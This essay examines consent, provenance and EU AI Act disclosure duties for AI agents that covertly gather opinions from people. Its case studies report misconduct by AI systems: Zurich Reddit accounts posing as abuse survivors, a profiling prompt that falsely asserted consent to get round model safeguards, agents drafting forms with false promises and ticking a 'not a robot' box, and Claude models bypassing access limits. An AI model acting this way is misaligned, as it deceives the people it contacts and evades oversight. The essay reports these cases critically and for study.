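# Consent and provenance for opinions that AI agents gather from people who think they are talking to peers

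## What happens when an AI agent asks strangers for their opinion

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over several steps, such as posting, messaging or filling in forms, with little human direction. Some agents can use a website account to post a question and read the replies. When an agent draws out opinions, preferences or advice from people who take it for a human peer, this is covert elicitation. Their answers can be valuable long after the conversation ends, because AI developers train models on records of what people prefer. Whether anyone may gather, keep and train on such answers is a question for law and research ethics, and partly for philosophy.

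Definitions of "agent" vary. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, required a system to work with minimal oversight, pursue a high-level objective by breaking it into subgoals, change things in the world through tools, and cope with vague instructions. An ordinary chatbot responds to its user, but a system with all four properties can also address people who never chose to use it. A respondent is anyone who answers an agent's question, whether or not they know they are part of a data collection. The operator is the person or organisation that sets the agent its task and runs it.

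### One answer, from the forum to the model

In an invented example, an agent poses as an ordinary member of an advice forum, posts two drafts (A and B) of a letter to an estranged brother it has made up, and asks which one it should send. Eight hundred people answer once each, 680 in the public thread and 120 in private messages. Sixty of them mention their own health, and 440 (55%) prefer draft A.

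Suppose one of the private answers comes from a woman who prefers letter A because her sister sent her something similar during her treatment for depression. The agent's software fetches her message and passes it to the language model that generates the next step. The agent's log, a running file of what the agent read, wrote and did, now contains her username, the time and her full message. A log can hold more than the conversation. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), a study in which agents interviewed participants, each turn produced a chat message, a short explanation of why the agent was sending it, and an entry in a private scratchpad for plans and guesses.

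The operator could delete the log at this point, but it may be needed to trace the agent's errors. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, a report on a workshop of thirty experts, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) write that logs that make such tracing possible can also amount to surveillance. They also warn that as an agent's memory grows, the data in it become less connected to the purpose that justified collecting them.

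Next, somebody writes a script that turns each reply into a row containing the question, the two letters, the choice, and perhaps the reason. These rows are preference data, records of which of two or more options people judged better. A reward model learns from them to score outputs, and developers then use its scores to train another model. By then the woman's message has a very small influence on how some assistant drafts apologies. The developers who train that assistant may have no idea that she thought she was helping a stranger with a family quarrel. They would know only if the data came with a provenance record, which states where the data came from, how and with what permission they were obtained, and how they were changed afterward.

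### Four ways of collecting the same words

The words "send letter A" could reach a training set by four routes, and people often apply an argument about one route to another.

- Copying: a program collects threads that people wrote for each other. No agent prompted the authors and nobody lied to them. The dispute is about re-use.
- Asking openly: the post says that an AI is asking. Anyone who dislikes that can scroll past.
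- Posing as a person: the agent claims to be human, outright or through an invented life story. University of Zurich researchers ran undisclosed AI accounts with made-up identities on Reddit, as *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) recounts, though their subject was persuasion.
- Asking without saying either way: an ordinary-looking account posts two letters and asks which reads better.

Saying nothing about being an AI may well be the most common approach among agents that contact people. Staufer and colleagues found that most of the 30 products they studied do not disclose by default that they are AI, either to users or to third parties. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) gives the everyday example of an agent that sends an email for its user to someone who may not know they are dealing with an AI system.

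Whether an AI agent deceives people by not disclosing that it is an AI depends partly on how deception is defined. Dougherty's *Deception and Consent*, a survey of the philosophical literature, defines it as intentionally causing someone to form a false belief. That covers some omissions, but not those that merely let an existing false belief persist. A bare question on a forum might therefore not count as deception, since members already assumed that everyone there was human. Bromwich and Millum (2018), in *Lies, Control, and Consent*, count an omission as deceptive if the context makes it imply something false, as when a doctor lists a drug's side effects and leaves out a serious one. An agent's post about "my brother" creates a false belief on either account, while the bare question is harder to classify. The question still counts as covert elicitation if the respondent takes the asker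 for a human peer, because that term depends on what the respondent believes.

### Who wanted the answers

Covert elicitation can begin as a research design. Scientists decide in advance to hide that the agent is an AI, usually because they think people would behave differently if they knew. There should then be a written plan and, at most universities, an ethics board that has seen it.

Companies can also use agents to gather feedback. A firm with a letter-writing product might tell its agent to find out which draft people like without revealing the firm's name. There may be no protocol, only an instruction in a settings file.

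An agent can also pose as a peer without anyone having decided that it should. Suppose a customer asks for the best possible letter to a brother. The agent breaks the task into steps and posts two drafts on a forum, writing as a member because that is how posts there read. Jenkins and colleagues note that one instruction can set off a cascade of smaller actions, and that a human supervisor may see only the final output. The operator might learn about the 800 people weeks later, from the log.

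The invented example fits any of the three origins, which all look alike to the respondent. They differ in what evidence survives and who has to answer for the deception. The EU's AI Act, for instance, divides duties between a provider, which puts an AI system on the market or into service under its own name, and a deployer, which uses the system under its own authority. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain "authority" as responsibility for the decision to deploy the system and for how it is used, which does not necessarily require technical control. On that reading, an operator could hardly disown a question just because no employee typed it.

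### Why the respondent's belief matters

One might reply that nothing much has happened, at least to the 680 people who answered in public. Anyone could read their answers anyway. The best-known response to this kind of argument is contextual integrity, a theory of the information scientist Helen Nissenbaum. Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, tied privacy to the norms of the particular setting in which people share information. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, restates the theory in a more exact form. Sharing is not a loss of privacy in itself. A flow of information respects privacy when it conforms to the legitimate norms of its setting, and describing a flow takes five values: who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what type it is, and on what terms it passes (the "transmission principle"). Here is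 the woman's private answer from the invented example:

| | What she believes | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Herself | Herself |
| Subject | Herself and her sister | Herself and her sister |
| Type of information | Advice, with a health detail | Advice, with a health detail |
| Recipient | A member with an estranged brother | An operator, then whoever trains on the data |
| Terms | One member helping another, in private | Collection under a false identity, for re-use |

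The words are the same, but two of the values have changed. Nissenbaum makes a similar point about cameras in public places. Passers-by could always see one another, but a camera removes that reciprocity because people can't see who is watching. She also reports a colleague's proposal to add a sixth value, for how information is used, and says she is increasingly persuaded. The use of information as training data is a good reason to add it.

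A breach of the norms creates only a presumption against the practice, which must then be weighed against the interests at stake, wider ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting. Patients who fear that their records will leak may lie to their doctors or stay away, which undermines the purpose of medicine. Members of an advice forum who suspect that a request for help comes from a machine might likewise stop answering, or leave out the personal details that make their advice useful.

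*The Danger of Contextual Integrity* criticizes the theory but acknowledges that it has become a dominant theory of privacy, if not the dominant one, among policy-oriented scholars in law and computer science. Jenkins and colleagues describe discussions in which experts disagreed about whether the theory can still work for AI agents. Some would discard it because no settled norms yet exist for such systems, while others would keep the core idea and change how people apply it. That dispute seems less pressing for the advice forum, where the agent gets its answers by relying on the norms between human members.

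Contextual integrity also counts against simply copying opinions that people have already shared, because that changes who receives them too. When an agent poses as a peer, there is a further problem, because people answer partly because they falsely believe they are talking to a peer.

### Whether the deception defeats consent

Each of the 800 people in the invented example agreed to answer. Philosophers disagree about whether lying about who is asking invalidates that agreement. Most of their cases concern sex, but their theories apply to consent in general.

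Dougherty takes the strictest view in *Sex, Lies, and Consent*, arguing that deception defeats consent whenever it hides a deal-breaker, a feature that would have led the person to refuse, however trivial it looks to others. If a man who loathes chihuahuas agrees to look after a friend's Great Dane, and the friend knowingly brings a chihuahua, the man has not consented to having that dog in his house. On this view, consent for the 800 answers has to be judged one person at a time. It is invalid only for people who would have refused had they known they were advising a machine, and the operator cannot identify those people from what they wrote.

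Bromwich and Millum accept that hidden deal-breakers can defeat consent but think this explanation would invalidate too much consent. Suppose a woman lets a friend store antique skis in her basement, neither knows that Stalin once owned them, and she would have refused had she known. Under this explanation, her consent would be invalid even though nobody deceived her. Bromwich and Millum think the problem is control instead. A lie defeats consent when the liar hides a fact that she has reason to think would decide whether the other person consents. Their example is a woman who collects fifty dollars for child refugees and intends to keep it.

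The operator's motive is therefore important evidence. If the agent's instructions say to pose as a member because people ignore bots, the operator has more or less written down that the truth would have decided whether people answered. Later approval does not help, on this account, because someone still controlled the decision when it was made. An agent that starts asking on its own is harder to classify, because perhaps no human knew about the pose when people answered. Dougherty distinguishes theories based on what the consenting person must be aware of, under which the cause of the mistake does not matter, from theories based on the asker's duties, under which consent is invalid only if someone failed in a duty. In this case, that would presumably be the operator.

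In *Not What I Agreed To*, Tilton and Ichikawa (2021) argue that a deceived person's consent may be valid but cover a different act from the one that took place, and that what it covers depends heavily on social convention. White lies that everyone tolerates don't change the act, and an advice forum probably tolerates changed names and ages in the same way. But by convention a reply there is advice to a person, and supplying opinions to a model developer seems to be a different act.

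*Consent and Deception* takes a more lenient view, arguing that deception need not seriously undermine consent, and much of the public seems to agree. Sommers (2020) had 51 people read about a scientist who lies about the purpose of a brain-scan study because he knows that the volunteer would otherwise refuse. On a scale from 0 to 100, their average rating of whether she consented was 72.55. In a separate experiment, about a man who took his twin brother's place in bed, the average was only 25.92. A further experiment, with 604 people, found that lies about what the act was reduced consent ratings more than lies about something the person cared about more. It is unclear whether hiding that a machine is asking counts as a lie about the act. Reading two letters and picking one is much the same activity whether a person or a machine asks, but giving advice to a brother in distress is not. Participants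 who thought that a lie about marital status left consent intact still judged the liar's behaviour highly immoral, so these ratings do not measure approval.

Much of this argument doesn't need to be settled before deciding about training, because it concerns people's agreement to answer. Nobody asked the 800 people whether an operator could keep their words and train a model on them, so they did not agree to that use, even under the most lenient theory. Informed consent is voluntary agreement by someone who knows what they are agreeing to because the other party has told them. These people did not give it for training, whether or not their agreement to answer was valid.

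### The decisions, in order

An operator who plans such a collection and a reviewer who judges a finished one face much the same decisions:

1. Establish the facts: what the agent posted, on whose instructions, by which of the four routes, and what the logs still hold. In the invented example, the 120 private messages and the 60 answers that mention health need separate attention from the start.
2. Decide whether the agent has to say what it is. According to William Fry's *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published*, a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, agents must disclose both that they are artificial and for whom they are acting.
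3. Find a legal ground for holding the answers. Personal data means information relating to an identified or identifiable person, which can include posts under a pseudonym. In EU and UK law the main duties fall on the controller, whoever decides why and how to process the data. American privacy law and the forum's own rules need checking as well.
4. If the project is research, take it to an ethics board. The board may be able to grant a waiver of consent, which is permission to run a study without informed consent on stated conditions. It may also require debriefing, in which researchers tell participants afterwards what they did and what they hid.
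5. Ask whether a design with consent would get answers that are good enough.
6. Write the provenance record while people still remember what happened.
7. Decide whether the answers are fit for preference training at all, which is a separate matter from whether the operator may lawfully hold them.
8. Where the collection went wrong, tell the respondents and remove their answers, from the dataset and as far as possible from any model that has already learned from them.

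## What recorded cases show

To judge a collection of answers, we need to know who asked, what the respondents believed, what the operator recorded, who approved the project, and where the data went. Two cases from 2025 left enough evidence to try to establish these facts. In the first, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI-written accounts to argue with members of a Reddit forum. In the second, a group of AI agents tried to run a survey experiment of their own design. Neither matches the invented letter example exactly, because the Zurich team wanted to measure persuasion rather than collect preferences, and nobody has reported that the survey agents posed as people to their respondents. In both cases, the evidence is scattered across drafts, prompts, press statements and timelines, and some of it conflicts.

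### How the Zurich experiment worked

r/ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum with nearly four million members. Someone posts an opinion they are willing to reconsider, and other members argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's mind, the poster awards it a "delta". From November 2024 to March 2025 the Zurich team posted AI-written replies there through accounts that looked like those of ordinary members.

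The team's unsigned draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes the procedure. Software first discarded posts that called for knowledge of events after 2023, then assigned each remaining post at random to one of three conditions:

- Generic: the language models saw only the post.
- Personalization: the models also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from the person's last 100 posts and comments.
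- Community aligned: the replies came from a version of GPT-4o that the team had fine-tuned (trained further) on older comments that had won deltas.

For each post, the models wrote sixteen candidate replies. Another model chose among them in a knockout tournament, and an account posted the winner after a random delay of ten minutes to three hours. A member of the team read every reply, including any invented identity in it, before it was posted. The system was therefore less independent than many current agents, and it is easier to tell who was responsible.

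404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reproduces a comment from an AI account that claimed, in a thread about sexual violence against men, to be a male survivor of statutory rape. Another account wrote about racism "as a Black man", and a third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* also describes accounts posing as doctors, lawyers, veterans and a surrogate mother who argued against banning paid surrogacy.

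### How often the accounts claimed to be someone

After the experiment became public, Reddit allowed the forum's moderators to release an archive of the AI-written comments. *How Far Did They Go?* analyses 1,532 of them, from 33 accounts. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, labelled each comment against written definitions. It labelled 657 comments (42.9%) as making a first-person claim to a demographic, professional or experiential identity, and 707 (46.1%) as referring to the other person's identity. Two-thirds of the comments contained at least one of the two.

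Most of the comments (64.7%) appealed to personal experience, while only 3.9% cited formal credentials. A language model has no personal experience, so these appeals gave readers a false reason to trust the comments. The other comments may only have left in place the reader's assumption that a person wrote them. "The accounts posed as people" is therefore too coarse a description for establishing the facts of a case, because some members argued with a supposed abuse survivor and others with an account that merely didn't mention being an AI.

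The authors checked the identity figures fairly lightly, reviewing 50 positive and 50 negative cases and finding no systematic errors. They did a more thorough check of the labels for cues that tend to trigger shortcuts in reasoning, such as a single vivid case offered as evidence of how common something is (43.8% of comments). Two people judged 400 examples, and the model's labels matched theirs 94.7% and 96.0% of the time. The authors treat these figures as an upper bound because they had revised their definitions using the same examples.

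The analysis also found disagreement in 93.3% of comments, compared with a much lower rate among human members. This difference is less striking than it looks, because the forum's rules require every direct reply to challenge the post, and the human figures come from earlier studies rather than from the same threads. The archive omits which model or condition produced each comment, so the released data cannot confirm The Decoder's suggestion that the invented identities belonged to the personalization condition.

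According to the team's draft, nobody on the forum raised the concern that AI had written the comments. That is decent evidence that members believed they were talking to people, though people can have suspicions without voicing them.

*We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* (Alpert and Adams, 2025) reports that the team eventually disclosed 34 accounts, of which Reddit had removed 21. The moderators published the names of the other 13. In Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, a Reddit spokesperson said the company had identified most of the accounts before the researchers disclosed the experiment. Reddit also says it did not know about the study. Both statements can be true, because a platform can recognise an account as fake without learning who runs it or why.

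### What the researchers measured and what they collected

The draft reports that 18% of personalized replies won a delta, as did 17% of generic replies and 9% of community-aligned ones, against 3% for human members. Press coverage repeated the conclusion that the AI was three to six times as persuasive as people. The counts behind that claim need some care:

| Count | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
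| 1,061 | Posts the team had replied to when it wrote the draft | *Can AI Change Your View?* |
| 478 | Posts left after the team dropped those that had since disappeared | *Can AI Change Your View?* |
| 1,783 | AI-written comments over the whole experiment | The Decoder |
| 137 | Deltas those comments received | The Decoder |
| 1,532 | AI-written comments in the later analysis | *How Far Did They Go?* |

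Dividing 137 by 1,783 gives a success rate of 7.7%, lower than the draft's figure for any of its three conditions. The difference may come largely from the deleted posts, which made up more than half of the draft's original sample. If people more often delete posts after unpersuasive replies, excluding those posts makes the AI look more persuasive. Alpert and Adams add that the design did not control for other bots, trolls, or the forum's reward system. The persuasion result is therefore less certain than the headlines suggested.

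The weakness of the result hardly matters to the question of consent, however, because the team collected the same material whether or not its statistics hold up. For a typical post in the personalization condition, the team had a person's stated opinion, a profile of that person, the argument an AI had made to them, and a sign of whether it had worked. The team could also read whatever the person wrote back. The draft reproduces an exchange from an ordinary human discussion in which the poster thanks another member for raising factors the poster had ignored, then awards a delta. Such replies show what someone found convincing and sometimes why.

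The team obtained the opinion and the delta in different ways. People wrote their original posts for the forum before any AI account had spoken to them, so the team merely copied those. The team covertly elicited the deltas and replies, which people wrote in response to accounts posing as members. A delta is also a judgement about the quality of a text. It is not a choice between two letters, but it could become preference data if replies that won a delta were compared with replies that didn't.

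The profile is different again, because nobody had volunteered it. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* prints the instructions for the profiling model. The instructions cast the model as an expert investigator and direct it to clues such as regional slang, mentions of a first job, and the forums a person visits. The model was to use these clues to choose an age band, a gender, an ethnicity and a political orientation, and to name a city or country if it could. Members had left the clues across many conversations with different people. The Decoder reports that the researchers defended the profiles as broad sociodemographic attributes and described a two-step process meant to protect privacy.

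In the same instructions, the researchers falsely told the model that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", and then told it not to worry about ethics or privacy. Alpert and Adams take this as an attempt to get round the models' safety restrictions. That is the obvious reading, although the researchers declined to answer 404 Media's questions. *How Far Did They Go?* describes the agents as instructed to set ethics aside in their arguments, but the text that 404 Media printed comes from the profiling step.

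A sentence like that is dishonest, and it could also mislead people who later handle the data. If another team had received the prompts and outputs without any explanation, it would have found an assertion of informed consent stored next to the data, with nothing to show that somebody had written it to make a model cooperate. A claim of consent inside a prompt is evidence about the prompt's author, and it can't replace the wording that participants saw and a record of their agreement.

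### What the ethics committee approved

The draft states that the university's ethics committee approved the study, and the researchers gave the moderators an approval number. In the university's more complicated account, reported by Research Live, the committee received an application in April 2024 for a project on whether AI could reduce polarisation in "value-based political discourse". One of the project's four studies involved AI-driven conversational agents in online forums.

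The committee called that study "exceptionally challenging" and recommended that the researchers justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules. It had no power to enforce these recommendations. The researchers admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments, and participants learned of the experiment only after it was over.

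The design also changed after the review. In *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), the public notice that revealed the experiment, the moderators write that the committee had authorised arguments based on values, and that the researchers switched to personalized ones without consulting it again. The moderators also object to a provision the researchers had mentioned to them, which let a group of studies go to the committee before the details of each were settled. If their account is right, the committee never assessed the profiling, which collected more about individuals than any other part of the study.

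Even a careful ethics committee might have missed the invented identities. In *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (Horizons, 2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst said she would have required the moderators' authorisation and a debriefing, but might not have foreseen that the AI would pose as a trauma therapist or an abuse victim. A language model that writes sixteen drafts per post will produce content that no application described. "Approved by an ethics committee" in a dataset's description could therefore mean several things, and a reviewer needs the application, the committee's opinion and the date of each later change to know which.

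### The defence, the reaction and the data

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025. They apologised for breaking the rules but argued that the importance of the subject justified it and that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. In The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025), they defended the secrecy by arguing that real manipulators would not identify themselves either, so a realistic test required people to be unaware. They also maintained that none of the comments advocated harmful positions, which is hard to reconcile with The Decoder's report that one account argued for killing people born with severe disabilities.

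The argument from realism is more serious, because people who know they are in a persuasion study may well read more warily. But researchers can disclose that a study is taking place and still conceal much of it. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tested covert persuasion on people who had given informed consent at the start, after the researchers told them they might encounter persuasive information. Those conditions differ from an unsuspecting forum, but the study suggests that the Zurich team had more options between full disclosure and none than its defence allowed. The small effect is also a reason not to treat a delta, which someone awards in the middle of an argument, as a lasting change of view.

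The forum's moderators wrote that they would have refused permission if asked. They complained to the university, demanded an apology and asked it to advise against publication. But one moderator told Retraction Watch (*Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*) that the forum was happy to give data and help to researchers who approached it beforehand. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, worried about the forum itself and asked whether its members would still trust that they were arguing with people. A review that considers participants one at a time doesn't detect that kind of harm.

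At first the university largely backed the researchers. It gave the principal investigator a formal warning but told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be out of proportion to their importance. The moderators made the experiment public on 26 April. Reddit's chief legal officer then called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. Within days the researchers decided not to publish. The university promised stricter review and said it would coordinate with online communities before future experiments.

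The respondents know which university studied them, but the names of the researchers who questioned them and read their posting histories are still not public. The university withheld the names and even the researchers' department for privacy reasons, and the moderators withheld the names too. There was some cause for this, since one researcher wrote to a colleague about receiving dozens of death threats.

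Research Live reports that the researchers later apologised to the forum and said they had permanently stopped using the dataset. Stopping use does not require deleting the data, and their statement does not make clear what happened to the inferred profiles. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) lists the bans, the withdrawal of the draft and the formal warning among the consequences, but no lawsuit. The AI-written comments are now a public research dataset, and whether anyone should reuse them is a separate dispute.

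### When agents ran the study themselves

The second case involves much less deception and human planning. AI Village is a public project that gives AI models their own computers, internet access and a shared group chat, then sets them a goal. In 2025 its staff asked six models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, to design, run and write up an experiment on human subjects. The models chose to study how much people trust recommendations from an AI.

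AI Digest's *Design, run and write up a human subjects experiment*, a timeline that a Claude model wrote and that warns of possible inaccuracies, describes AI agents' plan for an experiment with 18 conditions and 126 participants. The agents recruited 39 people, then discovered that none of them had written the step that assigned participants to conditions. Their survey had asked for the last digit of each person's birth year, which was supposed to determine the assignment. Without that step, the agents had no conditions to compare and could not answer their research question.

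The promises in the agents' documents are more relevant to consent. Tekofsky's *Research Robots* describes how Claude 3.7 Sonnet drew up a screening form for in-person sessions, with rooms, time slots and human experimenters that did not exist. GPT-5 wrote a survey that promised payment and referred to an ethics review board, though there was no money for participants and no board. GPT-5 never showed its survey to anyone, but the staff were worried enough about the group's general direction to send three messages to keep the agents from misleading people. They also asked the agents to consider a design without payment, confidentiality or ethics approval.

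The materials still included a promise of confidentiality. A staff member pointed out that AI Village is public, and the agents replaced the promise with a warning that anyone could view the responses. According to the timeline, recruitment came after this correction, so the 39 people probably saw the warning.

None of this required an intention to deceive. Consent forms usually mention payment, confidentiality and an ethics board, so a language model trained on thousands of them will tend to mention these too. The result is worse than an obviously incomplete form because it reads like one from a real study. Anyone who inherits answers collected this way should check each promise against the facts. They should also find out which version of the form each respondent saw, since an agent can rewrite it many times in an afternoon.

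Recruitment was also chaotic. According to Tekofsky, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran an email campaign using mostly made-up addresses, and a Twitter post then brought in more people. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote individually to more than 25 professors and got almost no response, according to the timeline. The staff had suggested using email and Twitter, but the agents wrote the messages. To find participants, o3 also tried to open an account on the forum Hacker News. It ticked the box declaring that it was not a robot, then failed the audio test that followed.

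The agents' incompetence should not be very reassuring. These models are now more than a year old, and the obstacles that stopped them were largely practical: login checks, suspended accounts, and a survey tool with a limit of ten free responses. A more capable agent would get past more of these obstacles, but it might not notice that it was promising a payment nobody had authorised. In this case, the people watching noticed first.

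### Other covert accounts and unprompted agents

Like the Zurich team, other researchers have run automated Reddit accounts that posed as people. *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026) describes accounts that gave awards to users' posts, some presented as bots and others as people. One of the "human" accounts introduced itself as a longtime fan of the site, but both kinds ran on the same automated procedure. The researchers did not obtain informed consent, because they wanted realistic encounters. They considered it unviable to message participants privately, because they thought few would remember the award, and instead planned a single public post when the paper was published.

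That experiment studied behaviour, not opinions, and its deception was far milder than an invented rape. But it shows that a debriefing may be no more than a post, and someone who received an award and doesn't happen to see the post will never know they took part.

Both Reddit experiments began with a decision by researchers to hide something. Evidence about agents that make contact on their own initiative comes mainly from developers. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes what its Claude models did on real websites during tests and everyday company use. It sorts the behaviour into four kinds:

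- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website when the model should not have done so;
- working around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token;
- using link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own web tool.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic describes the impact as minimal and withholds the organisations' names, partly at their request. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

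None of the four kinds involves asking strangers for their opinions. The forms are the closest, because a person may well receive a form submitted on a real website and take it for genuine. The report does show that an agent can take a consequential step on a public website that its operator never intended. An unprompted post on an advice forum, as in the invented example, needs only a step of that sort and is less unusual than several of the things Anthropic found. The example is therefore plausible, but it is not a documented case.

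Companies that deliberately send agents to collect opinions would be harder to detect. The Zurich experiment became public because the researchers disclosed it, as their protocol called for. A product test need not include disclosure, and the agent's questions would look like anyone else's. The shortage of public examples is therefore poor evidence that the practice is rare.

### Whether such answers have reached preference training

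Neither the two main cases nor Anthropic's report shows that covertly gathered answers were used in preference training. The Zurich researchers used their deltas to measure persuasion, and the AI Village agents wrote up a failed survey. Other cases may exist, since a developer that had trained on such answers would have little reason to disclose it.

The Zurich study came close to training a model on covertly elicited opinions. Its community-aligned model was trained on comments that forum members had rewarded with deltas, so human approval determined which texts were included. Those deltas predated the experiment and came from discussions the team took no part in, so the training reused copied material without covert elicitation. But the AI accounts later won deltas of the same form, which the team could have used in another round of training with the same method.

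Others could also have collected the answers without the researchers' help. Members argued with the Zurich accounts in public threads, and Retraction Watch notes that OpenAI has an agreement with Reddit to train its models on Reddit content. Reddit removed the AI-written comments after the experiment became known. A copy of the threads made during the preceding months would have included those comments and the human replies, without any label showing that the replies were answers to a machine.

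## When an agent must say that it is an AI

The Zurich experiment ended more than a year before the EU's main rule on undisclosed AI took effect. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI. The rule applies to systems already on the market by that date, but not to earlier conversations. If the agent in the invented example had gathered its 800 answers in July 2026, nobody would have breached Article 50(1).

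The Article is short, and most of the detail comes from guidelines that the European Commission issued on 20 July 2026. These are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the Act means, but regulators are likely to start from the guidelines. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, uses the Commission's four conditions to explain the duty to companies.

### The four conditions

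The duty applies only if a system satisfies all of these:

- It is an AI system. Out-of-office emails and other simple automatic replies don't count.
- The provider intends it to interact with people. Interaction means a two-way exchange, which can be as short as one message and one reply, and the AI may be the one to start it.
- The interaction is direct. The system itself communicates with the person, usually in real time or close to it.
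- The other party is a human being, as opposed to another program.

The letter agent seems to "interact" with people in the European Commission's sense. The Commission counts AI content that elicits a human response as interaction, and its examples of covered systems include AI bots on social networks. The letter agent asks people a question and seeks an answer, both in ordinary language. An operator might object that the Commission leaves out systems that just collect one-time feedback, and that each of the 800 people answered only once. But the Commission's example of such a system is a spam filter, which people don't converse with.

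### What the agent must disclose, and when

Under paragraph 31 of the guidelines, an agent must disclose that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is acting. It must tell the person who gave it the task and any other people it deals with, for instance when it manages correspondence or negotiates a contract.

When a provider can't predict whom an agent will contact, the European Commission expects the provider to build disclosure into the agent's architecture and to instruct the agent to identify itself whenever it is reasonably likely to meet a person. This covers the version of the invented example in which the agent decides on its own to consult a forum. An agent that can post on forums is reasonably likely to meet people there, so the provider could hardly excuse itself by saying that it never foresaw that particular post.

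The duty to name the person behind the agent has a weaker legal basis than the duty to disclose the AI. The Commission describes Article 50(1) as a duty to inform people that they are interacting with an AI system. It adds the requirement to name the person because someone should be accountable when an agent acts with delegated authority, but a court could decide that the Article doesn't require this. The name may still be what a respondent most wants to know, since someone who would happily advise a stranger's AI assistant might not want to do unpaid work for a letter-writing company.

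The agent must tell each person that it is an AI no later than their first interaction. A notice in the opening post reaches people who read the thread from the top, but it may not reach someone who follows a link to the middle of the thread or gets a private message from the agent. It would be safest to put a notice in the opening post, in each of the agent's public replies, and at the start of each of the 120 private conversations. An announcement after all 800 people have answered comes too late to satisfy the Article.

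The provider can choose the form of the notice, as long as people will notice it and understand it. The Commission lists several forms that are not enough on their own:

- a statement in the terms and conditions, a web address or the documentation;
- a watermark or other mark that only a machine can read;
- a vague word such as "assistant";
- a technical remark such as "this system uses LLMs".

On the advice forum, that would presumably rule out a username like "LetterAssistant" or a line at the bottom of a profile page. Opening with "I am an AI agent asking on behalf of [company name]" would probably be enough. One prominent notice usually suffices, but the Commission thinks reminders are likely to be necessary where people may express emotional distress. A private conversation about estrangement and depression fits that description. The agent must also say that it is an AI when someone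 asks or seems confused about it.

A notice of this kind could satisfy Article 50(1) even if the brother did not exist, because the duty is only to tell people that they are talking to an AI. The notice also need not mention that the answers may train a model, which data protection law governs.

### The exception for obvious cases, and the fines

Apart from an exception for law enforcement, a provider can skip the notice only if a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person would find it obvious that they are dealing with an AI. The European Commission wants to limit this obviousness exception to cases where there is almost no doubt. Its examples include computer-controlled characters in a single-player video game and a coding tool available only to professional developers. It rejects the argument that people will recognise an AI because they know in general that such systems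 exist.

An operator who wants an agent to pass for a forum member can't sensibly argue that members would recognize it as an AI. A few of the 800 members might have guessed, but the test is whether an average member of the foreseeable audience would have. On a public forum, that audience may include children, older people and people with disabilities, which makes the exception even harder to use.

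Authorities can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million would risk at most €60,000. Because authorities consider whether a breach was intentional, instructing an agent to pose as a member could raise the fine. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may complain, including people the agent never contacted.

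### When the operator orders the agent to pose as human

Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act binds providers, but the person who tells an agent to pose as a human may be only a deployer. Deployers have separate disclosure duties for emotion recognition, biometric categorisation, deep fakes, and text that informs the public on matters of public interest. None of these duties covers a post about an estranged brother. An operator that buys a finished agent and tells it to write like an ordinary member might therefore not breach Article 50.

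Many operators are also providers, which narrows this gap. According to the European Commission, an organisation that develops an interactive system in-house and puts it into service under its own name is a provider, even if nobody else uses the system. A company that modifies someone else's generative system, for example with new training data, and puts the result into service under its own name also becomes a provider. So an operator that built its letter agent from a commercial language model and its own software would probably have to make the disclosure itself, while one that only typed an instruction into a bought product probably would not.

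In the second situation, the provider still has a problem, because it must ensure that people are told they are dealing with an AI throughout the system's life, whoever deploys it. A provider would struggle to defend an agent that stops identifying itself as soon as a customer asks it to. But the provider is responsible for the system as it put it on the market. If the customer had to break into the software to remove a well-built notice, the provider would have a much better defence, and the customer might have changed the system enough to become a provider itself.

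Other laws can still bind a deployer. Article 5 of the Act bans anyone from using some manipulative and deceptive techniques, but only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A question about two letters rarely would. EU consumer law prohibits misleading people about the main characteristics of a product, but the operator isn't selling the members anything. Data protection law is more likely to apply, since it regulates what the operator does with the answers.

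Someone who uses an agent for purely personal purposes, such as writing a letter to a brother, is not a deployer under the Act and has none of a deployer's duties, but the provider's duty remains. That duty also applies to providers outside the EU if people in the EU use the system's output, although the Commission would not apply it merely because of incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use. An American company whose agent posts on a forum with many European members would find it hard to argue that their replies were unforeseeable.

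### When a person checks the text first

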